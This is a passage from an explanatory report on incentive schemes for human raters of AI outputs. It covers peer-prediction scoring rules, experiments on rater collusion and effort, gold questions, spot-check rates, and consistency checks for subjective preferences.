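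Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse, but it may not keep the line where the designer wants it. Suppose the designer wants raters to approve only the top 20% of items. A rater right at that line expects their partner to answer "good" 31% of the time on this item and 20% of the time on others, so "good" has an expected score of 0.11 and "bad" has −0.11. Raters just below the line therefore also gain by answering "good", and the line falls until they approve half of all items. The robust truth serum and Kong's rule also lead raters to approve half.

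A company that pays raters by one of these rules therefore can't rely on a strict instruction to make them approve only excellent answers. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking raters for three levels, such as low, medium and high, scoring those by correlated agreement, and converting the three levels to two afterward. This gives the designer more cutoffs to choose from, though not every possible one.

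### What ordinary use does not provide

The rules need at least the following numbers of raters and items:

| Rule | Raters per shared item | Items | What the designer must know | Can blind agreement pay more than honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 2 | 1 | Nothing | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues | 2 | 1 | All the probabilities | Yes |
| Robust truth serum | 3 | 1 | Little, but raters must predict | Yes |
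| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 2 | 3, at least 1 shared | That careful raters beat chance | No |
| Correlated agreement | 2 | 3, at least 1 shared | Which answers go together | No |
| Kong | 2 | 4 shared, for two answers | Nothing | No, if raters treat every item alike |

Embedded feedback rarely meets even the smallest of these requirements. Copilot Arena's users cast about seven votes each, on completions for code that only they were writing. To score them against one another, the researchers would have had to show the same completions to a second programmer. That programmer would not have to use the completion they chose, so their judgment would no longer be embedded in a real task, and the first programmer might not want to share the code.

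The items must also be similar enough that the rate of matches on different items is a fair measure of chance agreement. One programmer might spend the day fixing web pages while another writes database queries. If drafts for web pages usually work and drafts for databases usually fail, two raters can match more often on the same draft than on different ones just by recognizing the type of task. The designer should therefore calculate B separately for each type of task, which requires more items per rater.

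The assumption that raters make independent errors is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose an annotator who is right 80% of the time is paired with an expert who is always right. They match on 80% of drafts, and the expert scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If the partner instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotator, they match on every draft and the partner scores 0.50. The rule therefore rewards sharing a colleague's mistakes more than being right. Two annotators who judge every draft by its length, or who ask the same chatbot, can also score 0.50.

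## How people behaved when paid by peer scores

Theory can show that lazy agreement is an equilibrium and how much it pays, but not whether people will settle into it. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled experiment on this question.

### Lying about Halloween candy

In one experiment, 1,988 people recruited on Mechanical Turk played 861 games. Each player took the role of a child trick-or-treating at one of two houses. At one house 20% of the candies were M&M's, at the other 70%, and the rest were gummy bears. The computer picked a house at random and secretly gave each player a candy from it. A clown then asked all the players which candy they had, and paid each one based on their own claim and the other players' claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check.

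The same group played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each earned $1.00 plus their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

Gao and colleagues tried four peer-scoring rules. Honesty by everyone was an equilibrium under all of them.

| Payment rule | Pay if all give the same answer | Pay if all are honest | What players earned | Games that ended in a fixed pattern |
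|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | $1.13 | About 46% (all M&M's) |
| Three players, any match pays $1.50 | $1.50 | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36% (all gummy bears) |
| Four players, unanimity pays a little less than honesty | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.87 | Under 5% (three against one) |
| Four players, unanimity pays very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.57 | Under 2% (all M&M's) |

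When matching claims of M&M's paid the most, everyone claimed M&M's in 8% of groups at the start and about 46% by the end. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to claiming M&M's during the game.

Plain output agreement, which pays the same for any match, was meant to remove the obvious target. It slowed players down, and 32% of them started out honest, compared with 16% under the first rule. But gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of candies), and several players wrote afterward that they had deliberately settled on gummy bears for this reason. Fewer than 4% of these games ended with everyone honest.

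The two four-player rules were designed to discourage unanimous answers. Under the first, a player in a unanimous group could always earn more by switching. The best fixed pattern was for three players to give one answer and the fourth to give the other, which is hard to arrange without talking, and few groups managed it. Under the second, unanimity paid less than a third of what honesty did. Collusion almost disappeared under both rules, but no group ended up honest. More than half the players under the first rule answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't understand the payment table. Players under the second rule earned slightly more than honest groups would have.

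So honesty has to pay more than blind agreement, and players have to see that it does and expect the others to see it too.

### Two-thirds were honest for a fixed fee

Another group of players earned $0.90 a round whatever they claimed, and two-thirds of them still told the truth in every round.

The phrase "not one honest group" exaggerates the contrast, because a group counts as honest only if all its members are. If two-thirds of people are honest and groups form at random, all four members will be honest in only 20% of groups. Comparing individual players is fairer, and the drop from two-thirds is still large. About 15% of players were honest throughout when matching on M&M's paid most, and 20% and 16% were under the four-player rules.

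The peer scores may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because players on fixed pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims. A group on fixed pay that could see one another's claims would have separated the effect of pay from the effect of seeing those claims.

The larger limit, which Gao and colleagues point out, is that honest reporting took no effort, because the candy was on the screen. The experiment shows that peer scores can lead people to misreport when they would otherwise have been honest. It can't show whether peer scores get people to read two long drafts they would otherwise have skimmed. It also didn't test the multi-item rules, which subtract the matches that raters would get without looking.

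### Telling people that honesty pays

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, that a truth serum makes people more honest. Most of them used Prelec's version, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such rules and finds the evidence that they improve reports sparse and generally weak. Much of that evidence doesn't test the rules themselves, because participants were usually told only that honest answers would earn them the most, not how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and notes that it would work just as well without a scoring rule.

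As a method of getting honest answers, it does fairly well. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) asked crowd workers to judge the content of a website under various incentive schemes. Workers who heard that the truth serum rewarded honesty were more accurate than workers paid by a conventional accuracy score. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices, and promised donations to charity that would depend on the honesty of their answers. Admissions rose slightly. (The survey also asked how many guilty colleagues would deny it, which sits badly with a rule that assumes everyone else is honest.)

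Two experiments compared what people say they would give with what they actually give. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked participants what share of their earnings they would donate, and Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on whether to fund a public good.

| | Hypothetical question | Hypothetical, told that honesty pays | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings donated | 77% | 47% | 44% |
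| Votes to donate | 81% | 66% | 40% |

The promise removed nearly all the exaggeration in one case and about a third of it in the other. In the voting experiment, warning students that people tend to exaggerate worked as well, and the promise affected only women and people new to such experiments.

A survey by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found no effect on answers about health, well-being and language skills. Schoenegger found that the promise changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

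The promise that honesty earns the best score can be false. Under a truth serum, it is true only if the other raters are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Lehmann describes a study in which energy experts forecast oil prices in Australia. Those who predicted a rise of 11–25% got high scores, and so did those who predicted more than 50%, but those in between got negative scores. An expert who honestly expected a 30% rise would have done better to lie. This is a problem for a company with a permanent team, because raters who get a score every week might find this out, while someone who answers one survey never will.

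Lehmann cites two studies in which participants were told the basic features of the peer truth serum, a rule that pays more for matching on rare answers. One study used it for peer grading in a class and the other for self-reports from online workers. Data quality improved slightly but significantly in both, though it isn't clear how well participants understood the rule.

### Ranking the neighbors

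*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) describes a field test in Amravati, India. The researchers put 1,345 owners of tiny businesses into groups of about five neighbors and had them rank one another on income, profits and assets. They then compared these rankings with what each owner had reported in an earlier survey.

Half the groups were told that a high ranking would improve a person's chance of winning a $100 grant. This made the rankings 30–34% less accurate, as people favored their relatives and close friends. Some groups were also paid by the robust truth serum, which scores a rater using other people's answers and predictions. They were told that honest raters would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, two-thirds of a day's wage, but not how the rule worked. This promise had more evidence behind it than most, because an earlier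 field test in *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) had found that honest answers maximized respondents' expected earnings, given their own beliefs.

When grants were at stake and people ranked their neighbors in private, the payments more than doubled how strongly the rankings predicted people's actual positions. Without payments, a person whom neighbors ranked ten percentiles higher was actually a little over one percentile higher on average. Payments increased that difference by 1.4 percentiles, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to twice as large. Across public and private rankings together, the gain was 0.9 percentiles and just missed statistical significance. Payments did not make what people said about themselves more accurate.

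Even at face value, this result is more about reducing bias than increasing effort. Group members had visited one another 22 times on average in the previous month and already knew who was doing well. The payments gave them a reason to say so instead of promoting a relative. A rater given two unfamiliar drafts has no such knowledge until they read them. Hussam and colleagues also caution that participants had no time to learn the rule from experience.

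### Paying for work by peer score

Only a few experiments have measured whether a peer score gets people to do work they could skip. In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025), 210 students in the United States had to guess which of two boxes the experimenters had picked. For example, the two boxes together might hold 120 yellow and 80 blue balls, with more than 60 of the yellow ones in box Q. Before guessing, students could count the zeros in a grid of digits to see one ball drawn from the picked box, or they could skip the counting and guess without seeing a ball.

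Students in one group got a fixed fee. Those in another gained 20p for each right guess and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group was paid by *peer betting*, which treats each answer as a bet that it will be more popular than expected. If the expected share for box Q is 60% and 82% of the others choose it, everyone who chose Q gains 22p and everyone who chose the other box loses 22p. The instructions explained all of this.

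Students paid by peer betting did the counting 14 to 16 percentage points more often than those paid a fixed fee. Paying for correct answers raised the rate by 23 points, so peer betting produced roughly two-thirds of that increase. This is the best evidence so far that paying by peer scores can increase effort. Students on a fixed fee often did the counting too, so some people make an effort without a bonus.

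Students could still have earned more by colluding. Suppose box Q holds 80 yellow balls and the other box 60 blue ones. A student who counts and follows the ball they see will be right 70% of the time, and will earn an average of 8p per guess if the others do the same. If 99% of students always chose Q without looking, each would earn 39p. The rule cancels all bets when everyone gives the same answer, but a single dissenter restores them. The students didn't collude this way. Those who skipped the counting chose box Q about as often as the announced percentage. Unlike the candy players, they weren't in a small fixed group whose members could watch one another's answers and start to match them.

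In a second study, Baillon and colleagues asked students in the UK about breaches of Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. Peer betting raised the share of answers admitting a breach by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Just showing students the previous week's figures had no effect. Peer betting made no difference when the questions asked about doing something "at least twice" instead of "at least once". With peer betting, students took longer to answer in the first week but not clearly in the second, so it is uncertain whether they thought harder. Since nobody knows what the students had really done, some may have said yes only because they expected admissions to go up.

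### When the details make people less honest

A company that scores its raters has to decide how much to tell them. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with a rule under which honesty is best whatever anyone else does. Participants learned the chance that a red urn had been selected over a blue one, say 80%, and simply had to report that number. Their report q set their chance of winning $8:

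1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue.

All participants were told that an honest report gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw how each possible report would change their chances. When the true figure was not 50%, this group gave a false one 53% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who were told only that honesty gave them the best chance.

The false reports leaned toward 50%, a shift that looks better than it is. Reporting a 70% chance of red instead of 80% lowers someone's overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. It looks attractive because it raises their chance from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but the urn is usually red. A calculator that worked out the overall chance brought false reports down to 40%, still twice the rate among people who saw no numbers.

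Keeping the rule secret seemed to help less once people could see their results. Another group began with only the promise, but saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their share of false reports (again leaving out the 50% cases) rose from 20% in the first two rounds to 41% in the last two of ten.

Feedback can also make people more honest. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants said which names they recognized from a list that included made-up ones. Nobody told them that honesty would be rewarded, but they saw their truth-serum score after each answer, and they gradually claimed to recognize fewer of the made-up names. Plausibly, people in both experiments used feedback to learn what the rule seemed to reward. They made fewer false claims after seeing their scores fall, but shaded the truth more when it seemed to lower their scores only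 a little.

Peer betting shows that a full explanation needn't do harm either. Guessing at random in that experiment saved some counting but had no other apparent appeal. None of these studies compared raters who had a peer score explained to them with raters who didn't, so the best advice on explaining one is still partly guesswork.

### Raters who judge thousands of outputs

Almost half the candy groups settled on M&M's within 20 rounds. A rater who spends two minutes on each pair of drafts gets through 20 pairs in 40 minutes, and one who does this work for months has far longer to discover what pays. A one-day pilot will therefore measure raters when they are most honest. A designer who wants to try peer scores should run them for weeks, alongside a group on fixed pay, and watch whether accuracy drifts.

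The designer can make the discovery harder by pairing each rater with a new random partner for every item and never showing what partners answered. Gao and colleagues suggest random partners for future experiments. But raters can also talk to each other, as Mechanical Turk workers constantly do in online forums. The researchers had to monitor these forums and limit each person to one game, but a company can't limit its raters to one session.

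Reporting a candy takes no effort, so fixed pay did well and peer scores could only make the results worse. Comparing two drafts costs $0.60 of a rater's time in the running example, so a tired rater on fixed pay has a reason to skim, and peer scores have room to improve the work. But that effort also makes a shortcut more tempting, because the shortcut saves work as well as raising pay.

At $5 a point under the multi-item rule, careful raters keep $0.30 per item after the cost of their effort, while raters who all judge by length can keep $2.50, more than eight times as much. In the candy game, the best collusion paid only about 1.6 times as much as honesty, and players had to find it by watching one another, whereas raters can find the length shortcut by looking at the drafts.

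Before paying anyone, a designer can estimate how tempting it is to rate by a cue such as length, format or a chatbot's verdict. They can use a batch of old judgments to score simulated raters who follow each cue. If any of these outscores the careful raters, showing people their scores will teach them to follow that cue. The test covers only the cues the designer thinks of, and the designer can't tell from peer scores alone whether raters have found another.

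If careful work does score higher, the designer can explain plainly what the score compares and why giving the same answer to every item earns nothing. That is safer than promising that honesty always pays, because raters may one day find a case where it doesn't. It also makes sense to report scores over large batches, so that raters don't react to luck on single items.

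## Checking a sample of judgments against trusted answers

Under the multi-item rule, two annotators who always choose the longer draft earn 0.5 points per pair, while careful annotators earn only 0.18.

Raters who take the shortcut score even higher when there are more possible answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown calculate that if all raters read a low-effort cue the same way, and it spreads their reports evenly over k answers, they score 1 − 1/k, or 0.8 on a five-point scale. Careful raters put in more effort, but could match that score only if they always agreed and used every answer equally often.

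Raters don't have to agree perfectly about the cue. At $5 a point, annotators who follow a free cue need to agree on only 56% of the pairs they share to keep as much as careful annotators keep after subtracting the cost of their effort ($0.30 per pair). Even a large group could settle on the same cue. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) point out that students grading essays could each combine several superficial features, such as length and spelling, and arrive at similar grades.

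### Why no peer score can rule this out

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no rule based only on raters' reports can always pay more for careful judgments than for reports that just follow a cue, when the designer doesn't know in advance how raters' careful judgments are related.

The proof considers two things that raters could report, such as which draft is better and which is longer. Suppose a rule can get honest reports of either. The same rule has to serve a designer who wants to know about quality and one who wants to know about length, because a list of A's and B's doesn't show which of the two the raters were judging. If reporting length pays more, raters have a reason to report length even when the designer wants to know about quality, and the reverse holds if reporting quality pays more.

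Accounting for raters' effort strengthens this result. If raters agree about length exactly as often as careful raters agree about quality, the payments are equal. But judging quality takes effort worth $0.60 and judging length takes none, so every rater is better off if they all report length.

By the theorem, every such rule has some situation in which a cue wins. This doesn't mean that every collection contains such a cue. If careless raters can only guess, a peer score can still reward careful work, but the designer can't be sure of this from the peer scores alone.

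### When peer scores increase the need for checks

A trusted verdict solves the problem because a rater can't match it by agreeing with other raters. When trusted verdicts are limited, the designer can compare some randomly chosen reports with them and pay for the rest either by peer score or at a fixed amount. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under conditions that many collections could meet, fixed pay never needs more checks than peer scores do, even though peer scores use more information.

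The annotators with two drafts show why. Suppose they earn $10 when a checked report matches the trusted verdict, and length is no better than a coin flip. For unchecked reports, they earn either a fixed amount or $5 per point under the multi-item rule. The designer must check at least this share of reports:

| Goal | Fixed pay otherwise | Peer score otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work is best if everyone else is careful | 20% | 0% |
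| Everyone earns more if all are careful than if all use length | 20% | 48% |
| Careful work is best even if everyone else uses length | 20% | 56% |

With fixed pay, a rater's earnings don't depend on other raters, so a single checking rate achieves all three goals. With peer scores, raters earn more on unchecked reports when everyone follows the cue, so the checks have to offset that gain as well as the effort of answering carefully. A rater who abandons the cue alone loses even more, because their careful answers no longer match anyone's.

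The table also shows a case the theorem leaves out: if raters already work carefully and expect others to do the same, peer scores can keep them careful without any checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown set a higher standard, that careful work must reward raters at least as well as any other equilibrium. That is the right standard for raters who stay for months and have time to find the other equilibria.

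Their main condition is that, if rating took no effort and nobody checked, reporting the shared cue would be an equilibrium and would pay more than honesty. They show that this condition holds for a dozen published rules when everyone sees the same cue and it points to each answer equally often. They also assume that raters care only about average pay and that the designer wants to reduce the number of checks rather than the amount paid. That goal suits a class in which students grade one another for marks, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system with fixed credit and random checks by teaching assistants worked well over three years in a large course.

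Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the main condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. If judging honestly took no effort, checking even one judgment in a thousand would make honest raters earn more, so a peer score that still favored the cue would be less useful than almost no checking. They also criticize fixing the size of the bonus, since a larger one reduces the number of checks, and paying raters the sum of their pay for each item, since paying them by rank often gets the same effort for less money.

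One proposal is to measure a peer score by the share of items a designer would have to check to motivate raters equally well. In one simulation, 50 raters judged 50 items each, working carefully on 60% of them and guessing on the rest. Output agreement motivated raters as well as checking more than 60% of the items would, and correlated agreement did as well as checking slightly less than half. With less careful raters, peer scores were equivalent to checking far fewer items, because each rater's score depended on other people's guesses.

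These results don't contradict the theorem, because the simulated raters had no shared cue and answered honestly. Xu and colleagues accept that easily noticed cues could still be a serious problem in practice, since noticing that an AI answer sounds authoritative is much easier than finding out whether it is true. Peer scores can replace many checks when careless raters guess, but not when they all choose the more confident answer. A designer who doesn't know which is happening should start with fixed pay and checks.

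### How often to check

The checking rate depends on the effort cost c, the bonus B for matching the trusted verdict, and how often careful raters (a) and the best cue (k) match it. Careful work must still earn more than it costs, so the designer must check more than

p = c / (B × (a − k)).

With the annotators' figures, the rate is 0.60/(10 × 0.3), or 20%. If choosing the longer draft is right 65% of the time, careful reading adds only 15 percentage points to accuracy, and the rate doubles to 40%.

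| How often the cue is right | Rate with a $10 bonus | Rate with a $20 bonus | Average bonus per careful judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | $1.60 |
| 60% | 30% | 15% | $2.40 |
| 65% | 40% | 20% | $3.20 |
| 70% | 60% | 30% | $4.80 |
| 75% | Not possible | 60% | $9.60 |
| 80% | Not possible | Not possible | No bonus is enough |

Doubling the bonus lets the designer check half as many judgments without changing the average payout to raters. If a trusted verdict costs $10, checking 10% of judgments instead of 20% saves $1.00 per judgment. In theory, the designer could go as far as a $100 bonus and a 2% rate. But a rater who judged 50 pairs would then have a 36% chance of never being checked, and would have to trust that the promised bonus was real.

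An experiment at Amazon suggests that this trust is fragile. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues had crowd workers draw boxes around faces in photographs. When most of the pay came as a bonus after the work, accuracy was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 when workers knew the full amount beforehand. The researchers think workers were unwilling to put in extra effort for money they might not get.

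Embedding feedback collection in real work reduces the number of checks needed because the rater already has some reason to be careful. If a bad draft would waste five minutes of a programmer's time, the benefit to the programmer of comparing drafts carefully is only $0.15 less than the cost. With a $10 bonus, checking 5% of choices covers the difference. The trusted reviewer can also look for problems that would never affect the programmer, such as a security hole.

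### Choosing gold questions

Getting a separate verdict for every check is expensive. If 200 annotators judge 500 pairs each, checking 20% of their reports could take 20,000 verdicts and cost $200,000, at $10 per verdict. It costs less if several annotators judge the same pair, because one verdict covers them all. A designer who puts the same 100 gold questions into everyone's work needs only 100 verdicts, which cost $1,000.

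*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good gold question should look like an ordinary item, and its answer should be certain. If careful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't indicate how much effort the rater made. If the question stands out, raters can answer only that one carefully.

They suggest using a reward model to find candidate questions, by choosing the pairs where it is most confident about what people will prefer. They tested one reward model on six datasets of human preferences. Among the 10% of pairs it was most confident about, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Experts can then remove any bad questions that remain.

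Liu and colleagues compared such questions with *instructed attention checks*, which tell the rater what to click. They paid 90 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, to choose the safer of two AI answers in nine cases. Two of the nine were tests, and people who passed both got a £0.50 bonus on top of their £1 pay. Half the participants saw the tests as ordinary-looking gold questions, and the other half saw the same two questions with an added line such as "Please select Response 1".

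| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven if they passed | Accuracy if they failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, as one would expect, because following an instruction shows only that someone read it. But the two differences are four points apart, less than a third of one question out of seven, and with 45 people in each group the gap could easily be chance. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well gold questions predict performance on hard ones.

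Using a reward model to choose the questions can also make them easier to game. If the model was trained on ratings from people who favored long answers, it will be most confident about pairs in which the better answer is also longer, and a rater can then pass by choosing the longer one. Experts who review the candidate questions should therefore judge them without seeing the model's choice, and the designer should check how often a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer, would be correct on the final set.

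The designer can choose gold questions that keep raters from profiting by following a cue such as draft length. When the longer draft is right 65% of the time, random checks have to cover 40% of reports. If the designer instead picks gold questions so that the longer draft is right on half of them, raters who always choose it earn no more than they would by flipping a coin, and gold questions need to make up only 20% of the work. This helps even when the longer draft is right as often as careful raters are, which matters if the mistakes from following length are the more harmful ones.

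*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes a more extreme version, planting only items where the cue (in that paper, an AI assistant's answer) is wrong. It proves that without such items, under any rule that pays only for accuracy, the cost of getting people to make an effort grows without limit as the cue improves. With two options, however, planting only such items would create a new shortcut. If the shorter draft were right on every gold question, a rater could earn every bonus by always choosing it.

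### Raters who do just enough to pass

Companies often pay a bonus to raters who get enough gold questions right. If raters always behaved the same way, the chance of misjudging a rater would shrink exponentially as the number of questions grew. A 5% chance with 25 questions would fall to about six in a million with 100.

But raters can respond to the test by putting in less effort, and the more comfortably a careful rater would have passed, the more they gain by doing so. Suppose a batch of 600 pairs contains 100 gold questions, and getting at least 70 of them right earns $500. A rater who reads everything is right 80% of the time and passes 99.4% of the time. If they flip a coin on one pair in ten, they save $36 worth of effort and still pass about 96% of the time, so they lose only about $18 in expected bonus.

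Raising the cutoff to 80 would remove that safety margin, but a fully careful annotator would then pass only 56% of the time. The designer has to choose between a test that raters can pass with less effort and one that careful raters often fail by chance.

Liu and colleagues analyze pass-or-fail tests based on the usual statistical estimate of a rater's effort. They prove that for any such test, if raters dislike risk and the designer sets the bonus and cutoff so that they make the desired effort, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

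Paying for each correct gold answer avoids the cutoff. Every pair then has the same chance of earning the same bonus, so an annotator who has done well so far has no reason to relax. Luck also largely evens out over a large batch, so this kind of pay is easier for risk-averse people to accept.

### When raters pool what they have seen

Reusing gold questions keeps their cost down but makes them easier to identify. In *All That Glitters Is Gold*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed that crowd workers who share information about their tasks can work out which questions are probably gold. No single worker has to recognize one, because the group can exploit the limited number of gold questions. The researchers built a system that did this and tested it on data from a popular crowdsourcing platform.

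Two common defenses failed. Designers can randomize how they hand out the gold questions, but the set remains just as small. They can also use a program to generate more gold questions at little cost, but the system still worked.

Checco, Bates and Demartini later found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who used the system spent more time on the questions it flagged but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. This shouldn't reassure a designer much, because a rater who learns to trust the flags has no financial reason to read the other questions and might start to skim them after a few weeks.

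A more reliable defense is to choose which items to check only after raters have answered, so that they can't recognize the checks while answering. The designer loses the savings from reusing gold questions but can recover some of them by turning each new verdict into a gold question, showing it to a few raters, and then retiring it. Random spot checks also show whether gold questions still work. If raters get 90% of the gold questions right but match only 60% of the trusted verdicts on similar ordinary items, they have probably learned to recognize the gold questions.

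### Showing raters the right answer

Hidden gold questions can identify a rater who misunderstands the task but can't correct the misunderstanding. *Visible gold* shows raters the correct answer as soon as they respond. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested it in the face-labeling experiment, measuring how closely workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones and scoring a missed face as zero. The photographs contained 1 to 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number rose.

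| Method | Accuracy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard pay for small and large groups of faces | 73.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Splitting photographs into smaller tasks | 67.5 to 71.7 |
| Workers adding to one another's boxes | 55.6 |
| Visible gold, one task in five | 75.5 |
| Visible gold, improved version | 79.3 |

Visible gold was the only method that beat standard pay. The improved version tested workers often at first, then gradually less often, down to one task in 20. It gave extra tests to those who failed, showed workers their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work and blocked people who kept failing. In an earlier comparison, there was no clear difference between offering workers a bonus and warning them that they could lose future work.

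The timing of the tests had more effect on whether workers stayed accurate than on their average accuracy. When all the tests came at the beginning, accuracy declined as workers went on, much as it did with no tests. It held steady when the tests continued.

Some of the improvement may have come from losing the worst workers rather than teaching them. Many people left after a few tasks when they encountered visible gold, and the improved version could block others. This is fine for a company that only wants good labels, but it may need to recruit more people.

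Visible gold suits judgments with a right answer that the designer can explain. An annotator who approved a draft with a security hole could see the line that caused it and learn to look for similar holes. Telling someone they were wrong to prefer a friendlier answer would mostly teach them to guess what the designer likes. But visible gold is the easiest kind to collude against, because every worker who gets feedback knows the item was a test. A designer can use it for training and keep a separate, hidden set for deciding pay.

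### Checking real work without spoiling it

Checks on embedded feedback have to leave the rater's own task intact. A paid annotator loses nothing when a designer tests them with a draft that contains a deliberate mistake, but if a programmer using a coding assistant keeps that draft, the mistake ends up in a real program.

One way to check judgments is to review a random sample of choices afterward. A day later, a senior engineer could judge which of the two drafts is better, without knowing which one the programmer kept. The review doesn't interrupt the programmer's work, and if the engineer finds a security hole in the kept draft, the programmer can fix it. The programmer has to agree to the review beforehand because the engineer needs to see the code.

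A system can also check users' judgments without a reviewer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) has two models, one known to be better than the other, answer the user's own request, and treats a preference for the better model's answers as a sign of careful judgment. Users still get at least one answer from a good model, and nothing marks the comparison as a test.

However, this is a weaker test than a gold question because the better model sometimes gives the worse answer. If its draft is better 80% of the time, a programmer who judges drafts correctly 80% of the time will choose it in 68% of cases, compared with 50% for one who chooses at random. That gap is 18 points, whereas a gold question would give 30, so it takes many choices to judge one programmer this way. The test also fails if the better model usually writes longer drafts, since a programmer who always picks the longer one will look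 careful.

Most users of a product receive no bonus, so checking their votes can't motivate them, but it can show how reliable their votes are. *Users as Annotators* uses the results to filter and weight the votes before training a model on them.

Planted mistakes are acceptable for paid annotators but have to look natural. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* recommends reusing real mistakes that earlier annotators caught, since these look exactly like the ones annotators are supposed to find. If there are too few real mistakes, the designer can add small errors to good drafts, which is easier to do in bulk but riskier if the errors look artificial. Mixing the two kinds makes it harder to tell which items are planted.

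The designer also has to keep the checks from distorting the training data. If a program picks at random which drafts to alter, the designer can drop those drafts from the training set, and the rest are still a fair sample. If the designer instead adds unusually hard drafts and leaves them in, the reward model will learn from a mix of tasks that differs from what real users send.

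## Collecting judgments of model outputs that have no right answer

A senior engineer can say which of two bug fixes works, but not which of two birthday poems someone should prefer. When raters can reasonably disagree, a choice that differs from an expert's or a colleague's doesn't show that the rater was careless.

A user choosing a poem for their own use can keep the one they like, and nobody has to compare that choice with anyone else's. Paid annotators have no use for the poem, and the rules described so far score them by comparing their answers with other people's.

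### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose annotators compare a brief answer with a detailed one. All read carefully, but 70% prefer brief answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. The system randomly labels the answers A and B, so two annotators' choices on different pairs match half the time. The multi-item rule subtracts those chance matches and pays $5 per point.

| Annotator | Matches a random partner | Multi-item score | Average pay |
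|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers brief answers and says so | 70% | 0.20 | $1.00 |
| Prefers detailed answers and says so | 30% | −0.20 | −$1.00 |
| Prefers detailed answers but chooses brief ones | 70% | 0.20 | $1.00 |

An honest annotator in the minority earns less than someone who flips a coin. Once the minority stops answering honestly, everyone chooses the brief answer and earns $2.50, and the developer never learns that nearly a third of people wanted more detail.

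Kong's rule treats the two groups equally in this example because it also pays annotators with opposite tastes. But real annotators rarely disagree about everything. If two annotators agree on half the pairs, because one answer contains factual errors, and disagree on the other half, where the answers differ only in length, their determinants average zero and the rule pays them nothing for careful work.

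### Asking the same rater twice

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues suggest *self-consistency monitoring*, in which the company shows an annotator some pairs a second time and counts how often the annotator makes the same choice.

In their model of annotators who attend to a share η of the items and flip a coin on the rest, the chance of making the same choice twice is

(1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2,

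where δ measures how much attentive people waver. (They contradict themselves with probability δ/2.) The chance of matching an expert is (1 + ηc)/2. Here c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that an attentive annotator prefers answer A and q is the chance that the expert does. Repeats are more informative than expert checks when 1 − δ is larger than c.

| Check | Attentive annotator passes | Coin flipper passes |
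|---|---|---|
| Expert, when 70% of people prefer the same answer | 58% | 50% |
| Expert, when 90% of people prefer the same answer | 82% | 50% |
| Repeat, δ = 0.02 | 99% | 50% |
| Repeat, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues used four preference datasets to estimate how many expert checks a company would need to separate good annotation from bad. For three of the datasets, doing this reasonably well took 100 to 500 checks per annotator, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. A company that can afford that many checks for every annotator every week could have the experts do the annotation instead.

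The case for repeats depends on how consistent attentive people are. Liu and colleagues assumed in their payment simulations that attentive annotators contradict themselves 1% of the time (δ = 0.02). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If all ten were attentive, δ was about 0.64, though this estimate is rough because the sample was small and people could also answer "about the same".

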